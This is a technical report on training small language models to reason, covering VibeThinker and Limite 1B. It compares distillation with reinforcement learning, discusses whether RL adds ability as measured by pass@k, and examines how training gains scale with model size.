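Weibo first trained VibeThinker-1.5B on mathematics with a 16,000-token limit, then raised the limit to 32,000. Xu and colleagues found that this gradual approach gave better results at lower cost. With VibeThinker-3B, however, the short early limit pushed the model toward cut-off or overly brief reasoning, and it did not fully recover when Weibo raised the limit. Weibo therefore trained the 3B model with a 64,000-token limit from the start. Xu and colleagues suspect that the 1.5B model had learned more useless reasoning from its noisier fine-tuning data and that the short limit removed it, whereas in the 3B model the limit cut mostly good reasoning.

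The fast software that generates attempts computes slightly different token probabilities from the software that trains the model, and this mismatch can make training collapse. To counter this, Weibo kept training on-policy, meaning the model learns only from attempts its current version has just written, and added published corrections for the mismatch.

### Rewarding shorter correct answers

Mathematics training has a second stage, Long2Short, which tries to shorten the model's reasoning after the first stage has made it accurate. It changes the rewards of correct attempts only. Let $L_i$ be the length of correct attempt $i$, let $s_i = 1/L_i$, and let $\bar{s}$ be the average of $s_i$ over the correct attempts. The new reward is

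$$r_i' = r_i + 0.2 \cdot \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\max_j |s_j - \bar{s}|}.$$

If the three correct attempts in the earlier example took 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 tokens, Long2Short would change their rewards from 1 each to 1.20, 0.96 and 0.84. These still sum to 3, so the group's mean reward is still 0.375. Long2Short never changes the group's mean, because deviations from an average always sum to zero.

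Keeping the mean fixed matters because GRPO uses it as the baseline. After the change, the correct attempts have advantages of 1.67, 1.19 and 0.94. The wrong attempts have an advantage of −0.76 regardless of length, about the same as before. The model still learns to produce all three correct solutions, but the shortest is reinforced most.

Under this formula, when exactly two attempts are correct, the shorter one always gets 1.2 and the longer one 0.8, whether they differ by ten tokens or 20,000. If all eight attempts are correct, their rewards differ only because of length. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the factor of 0.2, so the longest correct solutions get negative advantages as large as those of ordinary mistakes. MGPO gives such groups its lowest weight, which softens the effect, and Weibo may discard them altogether.

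### Code, science and a final round of imitation

After mathematics, Weibo trained the model on code and then on science questions. The model's programs run in a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted code. The check for science questions compares the model's answer or chosen option with the answer key.

A model trained in sequence may lose some of its mathematical ability while it learns to code. Weibo saved the checkpoint from each stage, had these checkpoints write solutions, and fine-tuned a single model on the solutions that passed the checks. Xu and colleagues call this offline self-distillation, because the teachers are earlier versions of the same model.

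Weibo selected solutions for training the student model by scoring each one with the average of $-\log \pi_\theta$ per token, which is higher when the student assigns the solution a lower probability. The student can learn little from a correct solution with a low score, while a very high score often indicates a formatting error or other oddity. Weibo therefore favoured middle-to-high scores and compared solutions only with others of similar length in the same domain.

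The last stage uses reinforcement learning to improve how the model follows instructions. Programs check explicit requirements, such as the number of items in a list or the presence of a keyword. Open-ended requests have no such test, so a separate reward model scores the replies against a rubric.

### Limite 1B starts from nothing

Prignano and colleagues trained Limite 1B from scratch on 237 billion tokens of text chosen mainly for its mathematics. The later steps resemble Weibo's: distillation, fine-tuning on targeted material, and RLVR on a planned sequence of problems. They trained it only lightly to follow instructions, because they intend it to solve one problem at a time or to run in many parallel copies inside a larger system.

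Limite's 237 billion training tokens are very few for a current language model. *MobileLLM-R1* reports that Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion, about 150 times as many. The 950-million-parameter MobileLLM-R1 model used 11.7% of Qwen3's amount, or about 4.2 trillion tokens. That is 18 times Limite's total, yet MobileLLM-R1 scored far lower on AIME, so the amount of text cannot explain Limite's advantage. The focus on mathematics or the post-training may explain it, but comparing two finished models cannot separate their effects.

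Limite shows that a small model can reach a high AIME score without starting from Qwen's parameters. But Paradigma also used distillation, so this result doesn't show that a small model can do so without learning from stronger models.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

The best-known comparison of reinforcement learning and distillation uses one base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Guo and colleagues trained one copy by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, or over five million attempts in all. They trained another copy by distillation, fine-tuning it on 800,000 responses that they had prepared while building DeepSeek R1. The distilled copy scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 and 57.2% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 47.0% and 40.2% for the copy trained by reinforcement learning.

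Distillation can work with far fewer examples than that. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that fine-tuning the same 32B base model on 920 of R1's solutions to AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 beat direct reinforcement learning.

R1 had to learn through large-scale reinforcement learning before it could write those solutions, and the compute for that training is not counted in the student's total. Neither result therefore means that distillation takes less compute to create the ability in the first place.

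A 32B model is also well above the size range this report covers. Guo and colleagues had mixed results when they trained smaller models with reinforcement learning alone. Their first attempts, with a 7B model and a 16B mixture of experts, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. But a later run on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. An 8B Llama model that they distilled from R1 scored 50.4%.

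Chandra, in *Sub-Billion Reasoning Didn't Start with RL*, describes the same problem in models below one billion parameters, which get stuck repeating tokens or giving trivial answers. Chandra adds that models under 3B do not consistently benefit from long chains of thought or simple distillation, and need shorter examples. VibeThinker-1.5B and Limite 1B are exceptions, so small size does not make the difficulty unavoidable. Both had much more elaborate training than the simple recipes Chandra warns about.

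The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) has the cleanest comparison of training methods at 8B parameters. Alibaba took a checkpoint already trained on teacher solutions and continued training one copy with reinforcement learning and another with on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own solutions and learns to match a teacher model's next-token probabilities at each position. This gives the student detailed feedback on its own work, including its mistakes.

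| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | LiveCodeBench v5 (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | – |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| After on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better on all three tests using a tenth of the GPU hours. But its results depend on the quality of the teacher and the student's starting point. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) applied the method to the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, with a 4B teacher that scored only 20.6% on AIME 2025. The student's score rose from 3.1% to 8.6%.

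Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They trained mostly small models on the same questions with both methods, and reinforcement learning beat distillation in almost every case. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning, which they tried on models of up to 3B, beat both. The strength of the teacher probably explains much of the disagreement, since DeepSeek distilled from R1 and they usually distilled from a 14B model.

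Distillation and reinforcement learning can also run at the same time. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) builds the teacher's preferences into the reinforcement learning objective and reports better results than either method alone, including on a 1.5B student. The evidence therefore favours using both, as VibeThinker and Limite do. Which method contributes more depends mainly on how good the available teacher is.

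The methods also seem to differ in what makes the reasoning long. Guo and colleagues found that R1-Zero, a 671B model that they trained by reinforcement learning without any teacher solutions, wrote longer answers as training went on and came to use words such as "wait" and "mistake" five to seven times as often. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports that small models gave more direct answers after reinforcement learning, but that these were not noticeably longer and did not use such words more often. This suggests that small models learn to write at length mainly by copying teachers that already do. Weibo's recipe fits that pattern, since it selects long solutions for the model to imitate and later uses reinforcement learning to shorten the model's own.

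### What the training costs

Xu and colleagues put the cost of post-training VibeThinker-1.5B at $7,800, based on 3,900 Nvidia H800 GPU hours at a rental price of $2 an hour. They compare this with 147,000 hours, or $294,000, for DeepSeek R1, about 38 times as much.

Weibo's figure covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It leaves out staff wages and the cost of writing the solutions that the model learned from. Most of those solutions came from public datasets, so other organisations had already paid for them. Leaving them out affects the comparison with DeepSeek, whose total includes 5,000 GPU hours for creating fine-tuning data. Those hours cost $10,000, which is more than Weibo's entire total.

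Neither total includes pretraining, the initial training on ordinary text. Alibaba had already pretrained the model that VibeThinker-1.5B started from. That probably cost several times $7,800, judging by a rough calculation for a smaller model. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, two to run the model and about four to work out how to change it. Pretraining MobileLLM-R1, which has 950 million parameters, on 4.2 trillion tokens would therefore take about $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. An H800 running at 40% of its peak speed would need around 17,000 hours, which would cost $34,000 at the same rental price.

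The same calculation gives only about 1,000 GPU hours, or $2,000, for pretraining Limite 1B on its 237 billion tokens. This leaves out the compute for attention, failed runs and post-training, but it suggests that a narrow model of this size is cheap to build even from scratch, once suitable text and a good teacher model exist.

Weibo has not published the GPU hours for VibeThinker-3B. The model has twice the parameters of the 1.5B model, and its training used attempts of up to 64,000 tokens and several additional stages. It very likely cost more to train, so the $7,800 figure for the 1.5B model should not be cited as the cost of reaching the 3B model's much higher scores.

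## Does reinforcement learning add ability, or bring out what the model already had?

Weibo's post-training raised a 1.5B model's score on AIME 2025 from 4.3% to 74.4%. Either the training taught the model new mathematics, or the model could already do much of it and the training made it do so reliably. Distillation can teach something new, since the teacher model's solutions may contain methods that are new to the student model. It is harder to tell whether reinforcement learning can, because the model learns only from its own attempts and a grade for each.

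The answer matters for forecasts based on parameter counts. If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the model already had, then pretraining and distillation set the limit on what a small model can do, and more reinforcement learning would only bring it closer to that limit. If reinforcement learning can add ability, a small model could keep improving without a larger one to learn from.

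Adding ability and bringing out existing ability overlap. A language model gives every possible next token some probability above zero. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that it therefore gives every possible solution some probability too. Training can raise a solution's probability from one in a billion to one in two, which for any practical purpose is a new ability, even though the solution was always possible. Experiments therefore measure how many attempts a model needs to solve a problem before and after training.

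### What a base model can solve in hundreds of attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8B Llama, on tests ranging from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, to AIME 2024. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but when the models had tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them.

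They also followed a 7B model through 450 steps of GRPO and tested it on 821 competition problems outside its training set.

| Training steps | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps brought most of the improvement in pass@1, with almost no drop in pass@256. After that, pass@1 rose another three points, while pass@256 fell by more than four.

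Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 1% of its attempts, and training raises its success rate to 60% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Pass@1 rises from 1% to 30%, while pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%. Something similar happened on AIME 2024, where a 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven.

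Yue and colleagues think the cause is how the model explores. Reinforcement learning trains it on solutions it already tends to write, and attempts that stray far from these are usually nonsense and earn no reward. Distillation doesn't have this limit. A 7B model distilled from DeepSeek R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested.

Wu and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained one 7B model on the same dataset in two ways. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the model scored 40.8% with one attempt after reinforcement learning and 36.0% after supervised fine-tuning. With 256 attempts, it scored 55.2% after reinforcement learning, 66.9% after fine-tuning, and 63.2% before either. Weibo chose its fine-tuned checkpoints by pass@k rather than pass@1, which is consistent with using fine-tuning to widen the range of problems a model can solve over many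 attempts and reinforcement learning to improve its accuracy on a single attempt.

### Longer practice for a 1.5B model

NVIDIA's ProRL project replied in May 2025 that such experiments had stopped too early. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that, according to ProRL, earlier studies may have trained on only one subject, such as mathematics, and for too few steps for the model to start exploring.

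Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe the prolonged training in *Scaling Up RL*. They trained a 1.5B model, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1, on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The training took eight successive runs and about 16,000 GPU hours, four times what Weibo used for all of VibeThinker-1.5B's post-training. Whenever progress stalled, they reset the reference copy in GRPO's drift penalty to the current model so that it could move further from where it began.

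Pass@1 rose by about 15 points in mathematics, 14 in code and 55 in logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from better formatting. The starting model had failed even easy arithmetic puzzles because it put its answers in a LaTeX box instead of the tags specified in the instructions. On several of the harder kinds of puzzle, the trained model often made no real progress.

Single-attempt scores can't rebut Yue and colleagues' argument, however. To test it, Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, gave the starting model and a later ProRL model 1,024 to 16,384 attempts, depending on the subject, at each of 3,404 questions. The trained model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved at least once.

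With many attempts, the trained model kept its lead over the starting model on some puzzles but not others. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% and the trained model only 30%. On three other puzzle types, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts shown.

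ProRL is therefore partly right. Of the 48 newly solved questions, 39 were outside mathematics, which supports its view that practice adds most where the starting model has had little training. But the starting model may already have had a small chance of solving those 48, since a model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as about 0.3%.

### When guesses count as solutions

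With 8,192 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the starting model solved 93.3% and the first ProRL model 83.3%. This gap is weak evidence of a loss of ability, because each problem has only a thousand possible answers. A program that guessed at random would find the right answer to 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts, and to practically all of them within 8,192.

Language models don't guess evenly across a thousand numbers, so luck helps them less than that. But a model with more varied guesses will reach the right answer by chance more often, and reinforcement learning makes answers less varied. Wu and colleagues measured the spread of final answers over 32 attempts and found that it fell by about half in the ProRL model. Some of the starting model's lead at very large k could therefore come from its more varied guesses.

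Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the solutions themselves. Among GSM8K problems that a model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts, the base model had written at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME 2024 problems, after they removed those that were easy to guess, the count was five of six for the base model and four of six for the trained one. These samples are small, but they make it unlikely that guessing explains most of the base models' success at around a thousand attempts.

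Programming provides better evidence, because a program very rarely passes every hidden test by luck. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover on programming problems, but Wen and colleagues cite another group whose trained model kept a lead over its base model on LiveCodeBench v6.

Wen and colleagues propose a stricter score for mathematics, CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. An 8B model checks the reasoning in each solution several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed well ahead on the stricter score on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every k up to 1,024. The difference was less apparent on two easier tests, and the training brought no improvement on Minerva.

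They also explain why rewarding answers alone can improve reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, $\beta$ the chance that flawed reasoning does, and $p$ the share of attempts with sound reasoning. In a large group, the average reward is $\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$. GRPO then gives the two kinds of attempt average advantages of

$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

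where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $p = 0.3$, these come to about 1.0 and −0.4. Sound reasoning becomes more common as long as it leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does.

This argument answers the objection that training only refines lucky guesses. It doesn't show that training creates new sound reasoning, because it assumes a model that already reasons soundly some of the time. The judge is also a weak point, because if it wrongly approves even one solution in a thousand attempts, the problem counts as solved.

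A nonzero pass@k shows that a model sometimes reaches the right answer, which is good evidence of some ability when the answer is hard to guess. A score of zero shows that success is rare, but the model might still succeed with more samples.

### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the points in a solution where training makes a difference. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without teacher solutions. On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 19.3%.

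The base and trained models then wrote solutions together. At each step, each model computed its most likely next token from the text so far. If the two tokens matched, the base model picked the next token in its usual, partly random way. If they differed, the trained model supplied its top token instead.

The mixed solutions recovered most of the gain, although the trained model supplied only about 4% of their tokens (4.5% on AIME 2024, averaged over responses).

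| Model | Test | Base (%) | Mixed (%) | Trained (%) | Share of gain recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 12.5 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 100 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2022–2025 | 10.0 | 18.4 | 19.3 | 90.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 71.1 | 85.3 | 84.4 | 106.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2022–2025 | 19.8 | 27.2 | 28.3 | 86 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 76.0 | 87.7 | 89.3 | 88.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH-500 | 46.2 | 57.5 | 59.3 | 86.5 |

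MATH-500 is an easier set of 500 competition problems. The 90.5% figure has a 95% interval from 77% to 109%, so the mixture may match the trained model or fall somewhat short of it.

Several simpler explanations failed. One was that training merely made the base model favour the solutions it already found most likely. If so, sampling more heavily from those solutions should work as well. Zhang and colleagues tried a method that does this, and it recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain on MATH-500 and gave no consistent improvement on AIME.

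The trained 4B model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start the same way raised its AIME score from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain. The later token replacements added another 5.2 points. Inserting the base model's own most probable token where the two models differed instead gave a score of only 14.7%, so most of the later benefit came from the trained model's particular tokens.

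Words such as "Wait" often introduce a check, but inserting them by a fixed rule did not work. Forcing "Wait" after certain formulas cut accuracy to 4.5%, although the trained model uses the word nearly six times per response. In the successful solutions that Zhang and colleagues examined, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

Four per cent of a mixed solution, which averages 6,217 tokens, is still about 250 decisions by the trained model. Each decision affects what the base model writes next, and the trained model reads the entire solution to make them. The experiment therefore shows that the base model can carry out most of the steps when guided, but not that it could have learned to guide itself from a few simple hints.

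The mixture also complicates the pass@k argument. With 256 attempts per AIME problem, the base and trained 4B models each solved about 61% of the problems, and the mixture solved 67.5%. Its lead is statistically significant over the trained model but falls just short of significance over the base model. Reinforcement learning had evidently taught the trained model useful choices that did not show up in its own pass@256 because its solutions had become less varied.

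These findings concern a modest gain. The trained 4B model scored 22.9% on AIME 2025 under an 8,192-token limit, far below VibeThinker-3B's 91.4%. Nobody has shown that 4% of the tokens would also account for VibeThinker's ability.

### A change of 26 bytes

If training mostly steers abilities that are already there, it should be possible to store what it teaches in very little space. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how little. They left a model's weights frozen and added a small correction to each weight matrix $W$:

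$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i} v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}.$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the strongest directions in $W$, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which many layers can share.

GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K by training 13 such numbers, or 26 bytes, and to 95% by training 120. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that a worked solution makes the model absorb many details that don't matter, whereas a reward carries at most one bit per attempt. Their GSM8K training used about 90,000 attempts, so the rewards held at most about 11 kilobytes of information in total. *Scalpel vs. Hammer* (2025) also reports that supervised fine-tuning changes a model's weights more than reinforcement learning does.

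A 26-byte update can't hold a method for solving word problems, so the model's other 7.6 billion parameters must already have contained nearly everything it needed. Morris and colleagues suggest that the update may mainly change the model's style, for example by making its answers longer.

The headline gain probably overstates the improvement in reasoning. In the paper's results on harder tests, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training, a figure taken from earlier work, and 91.8% with 13 trained parameters. That baseline is 12 points higher than the one used for the headline gain, and different prompts or answer formats could explain the difference.

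Tiny updates also recovered less of the gain where full training helped more. Across six mathematics tests, training just 196 parameters gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 87% of the average gain from full training. It gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose gain from full training was about 1.5 times as large, only 29%. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, in which case some of what the update brings out could be memorized.

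### New combinations of old skills

Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, take a middle position. They argue that reinforcement learning can discover new reasoning when it trains a model to chain basic skills it already has. For example, a model might be able to factor a number, test a case and check a result, but almost never do all three in the right order.

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues study a mathematical version of this with parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. Their model first learns from a mixture of short answers and rare long ones that work through the problem. Suppose it then works through the bits in 1% of its attempts and is always right, and guesses in the other 99% and is right half the time. If each round of training has the model imitate only its correct attempts, the odds of a worked answer double every round.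 After ten rounds, the model works through the bits 91% of the time, and its accuracy has risen from about 50% to 96%.

The model in this example had every skill it needed from the start, but reinforcement learning took it from coin-flip accuracy to answering reliably. Its pass@10 score would barely change, because ten coin flips already include a right answer 99.9% of the time. If the model had never written out the steps before training, there would have been nothing to reinforce.

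### Teaching GPT-2 arithmetic

A separate question is how much a model must already know before reinforcement learning can help. The RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* reports a common view that reinforcement learning for reasoning became workable only with base models from about 2024 onwards. Wu and colleagues give GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, as an example of a model in which reinforcement learning alone would be unlikely to unlock advanced reasoning.

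In June 2026 the AI researcher Hugh Zhang brought the 1.5B version of GPT-2 to 24% on GSM8K by combining supervised training on written-out solutions with reinforcement learning. GSM8K's full test set has 1,319 problems, so a score of 24% is far too high to be luck.

The final score alone doesn't show which kind of training was responsible. GPT-2 may have learned the arithmetic from the written solutions, and reinforcement learning may only have made it more reliable. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) reports that on the same test, GSM8K, reinforcement learning alone matched supervised training when applied to a partly pretrained model that had never been trained on a worked solution. That was a different model, so the result may not hold for GPT-2.

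This side project shows that GPT-2, a 1.5B network from 2019, can hold enough skill to solve about a quarter of a set of grade-school problems from GSM8K, though a single project can't establish how far the result generalises. It weakens the idea that models of this size were too small to reason in 2019. It is weak evidence about harder mathematics, because GSM8K problems take only a few steps of arithmetic. GPT-2 as OpenAI released it can also read only 1,024 tokens at a time, a small fraction of one of VibeThinker-3B's longer solutions.

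## How do the gains from reasoning training vary with model size?

GPT-2's 24% on GSM8K shows that a 1.5B-parameter network can learn some arithmetic reasoning, but it doesn't show whether a larger network would have learned more from the same training. A larger network could learn more in three senses: it could solve a larger share of problems after training (score after training), improve more over its score without the training (points gained), or improve faster per unit of training data or computation (learning efficiency).

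Suppose training raises a small model's score from 10% to 50% and a large model's from 60% to 90%. The small model gained more points (40 compared with 30), but the large model eliminated a larger share of its errors (75% compared with 44%). A forecaster who asks whether a few billion parameters are enough needs the score after training. Points gained and efficiency help show whether training narrows or widens the gap between sizes.

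### Reinforcement learning from 0.5B to 72B

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) give figures for all three in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, ordered from easy to hard. The study covers 63 trained models, with three repeats of each configuration. Answers were limited to 4,096 tokens, and the main test had 500 problems from outside the training set.

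Their measure is the test loss $L$, the share of test problems that the model gets wrong. They found that it follows a power law:

$$\log L(N,X) = -k(N)\,\log X + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters. $X$ is the amount of training, in FLOP or training examples, and $E(N)$ sets the overall level of errors for each model size. The slope $k(N)$ is the learning efficiency, so errors fall faster with training when $k(N)$ is larger. $K_{\max}$ is the limit that $k(N)$ approaches as $N$ grows, and $N_0$ is the size at which $k(N)$ reaches half that limit.

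For base models and training compute, one of their fits gives $K_{\max} = 0.135$ and $N_0$ = 13.1 billion. A 3B model has a slope of 0.135/(1 + 13.1/3) = 0.025, so ten times the compute multiplies its error rate by $10^{-0.025}$ = 0.94. If it got 85% of problems wrong before, it would get 80% wrong after. A 32B model has a slope of 0.096, and the same tenfold increase multiplies its error rate by 0.80, for example from 50% to 40%, which is twice the 3B model's gain in percentage points.

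The table shows this calculation for every size, along with the base models' scores after training. The "largest possible gain" comes from a separate, S-shaped formula that Tan and colleagues fitted to the first 30% of training and offer as a starting point for later work.

| Size | Slope k | Errors removed by 10× compute (%) | Largest possible gain (points) | Score after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
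| 0.5B | 0.005 | 1 | – | 7.0 |
| 1.5B | 0.014 | 3 | – | 11.6 |
| 3B | 0.025 | 6 | 7 | 18.2 |
| 7B | 0.047 | 10 | 19 | 33.8 |
| 14B | 0.070 | 15 | 25 | 45.0 |
| 32B | 0.096 | 20 | 33 | 54.0 |
| 72B | 0.114 | 23 | 31 | 60.7 |

Up to 32B parameters, larger models do better on every measure. The 72B model has the highest score and the steepest slope, but it gains slightly less from training than the 32B model, probably because it could already solve more of the problems.

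The efficiency advantage of larger models also levels off. The slope nearly quadruples from 3B to 32B, with about eleven times the parameters, but rises only 19% from 32B to 72B, although the parameters more than double. Early in training, the 32B model outperforms the 72B model at equal training compute because it can complete more training steps with that compute.

Models of a few billion parameters are too small to benefit from this levelling off. When $N$ is far below $N_0$, the formula reduces to roughly $k \approx K_{\max} N / N_0$, so halving the size of a small model nearly halves its learning efficiency.

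The limit is an extrapolation, since no model in the study is larger than 72B, and its value is uncertain. Fitting only the models up to 32B, to predict the 72B one, raises $N_0$ from 13 to 17 billion, and fits to instruction-tuned models give values as high as 28 billion. Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B follow the same form, but their limit is only 0.07 to 0.09 and their scores are lower.

### Why the law is not a ceiling for small models

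Taken literally, the fitted slope means that a 3B model would need about a trillion times as much compute to halve its errors. Yet VibeThinker-3B, which Weibo built from a Qwen2.5 model of the same size, solves 91.4% of AIME 2025. The tests differ, but a difference in difficulty could hardly explain such a high score if the possible gain were only seven points. The power law describes how one training recipe performs at each size, and that recipe works poorly for small models.

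Part of the trouble is the choice of problems. Tan and colleagues gave models of every size the same problems and ranked their difficulty by how often a 7B model solved them. The 0.5B model's final score was 7%. A model with a 7% chance of solving each problem would fail all of eight attempts 56% of the time and learn nothing from them. Prignano and colleagues instead estimated difficulty with the Limite 1B checkpoint they were about to train, and favoured problems it solved about half the time.

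The study's 4,096-token limit also means that it tests reinforcement learning on fairly short reasoning, since Limite's answers to AIME 2026 problems average about 30,000 tokens. The study leaves out the distillation that the best small models go through first. A fairer reading is that small models learn slowly from their own attempts when nobody has adapted the problems, the length limit or the starting point to them.

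### One teacher, students of several sizes

In January 2025, DeepSeek released the best-known set of distilled models, six open models fine-tuned on the same 800,000 responses without reinforcement learning (Guo et al., *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025 preprint). R1 itself scored 79.8% on AIME 2024.

| Model that DeepSeek started from | AIME 2024 after distillation (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 |
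| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 |

Among the Qwen students, going from 1.5B to 7B adds 27 points, while going from 14B to 32B adds three, which is less than one problem on the exam. The 70B Llama student does no better than the 14B Qwen student. The two smallest Qwen students also had the advantage of starting from versions specialised in mathematics, so the scores probably understate how much size mattered.

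Later work on the smallest of these starting models shows how much the result depended on training. *MobileLLM-R1* reports that DeepSeek's 1.5B student scores 23.4% on AIME 2025. VibeThinker-1.5B, which Weibo built from the same starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, scores 74.4%. The two models have the same parameter count, so the 51-point difference comes from post-training, apart from any effect of differences in test setup. This difference is larger than the 44-point gap between DeepSeek's 1.5B and 32B students on AIME 2024.

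In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment. They had one teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answer every prompt twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. They trained one copy of each Qwen2.5 student on the reasoning responses and another on the direct answers. The points the first copy gained over the second therefore measure the effect of training on long reasoning instead of direct answers.

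The table gives average scores on three open-ended mathematics tests (GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME) after training on 1.3 million general-purpose prompts.

| Student | Direct answers (%) | Reasoning (%) | Points gained | Errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 17.7 | 22.4 | 4.7 | 6 |
| 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.7 | 19.6 | 26 |
| 3B | 39.9 | 55.4 | 15.5 | 26 |
| 7B | 45.0 | 66.3 | 21.3 | 39 |
| 14B | 53.6 | 74.7 | 21.1 | 45 |

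The 0.5B student gained little. From 1.5B upwards, the points gained hardly depend on size, although the larger students removed a larger share of their errors. The 3B student with reasoning also edged past the 14B student without it. (That comparison ignores how much longer the 3B model's answers are, which changes the picture at equal compute.)

On open-ended tasks outside mathematics, such as answering questions about a passage, the gain instead peaks at 23.5 points for the 1.5B student and falls to 8.1 for the 14B student. Whether small models gain more than large ones thus depends on the task as well as the measure.

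Model size matters most clearly when the training data are narrow. Boizard and colleagues also trained students on 300,000 mathematics prompts alone. On the open-ended general tasks, the 0.5B student scored 8.2% after training on reasoning data, compared with 31.8% after training on direct answers to the same prompts. The 14B student scored less than two points lower with reasoning data. Specialised reasoning training seems to weaken a small model's other abilities. Limite, a far more specialised model, has a similar weakness. Prignano and colleagues warn that it may replace a request outside mathematics with a superficially related mathematical task.

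### When a strong teacher's solutions make a small model worse

The weak result at 0.5B fits an earlier finding in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025). Li, Yue and colleagues fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama models separately on long and short solutions to the same 7,500 problems, then compared average scores over five mathematics tests. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, wrote the long solutions, and an ordinary 32B model wrote the short ones.

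| Student | After long solutions (%) | After short solutions (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 |

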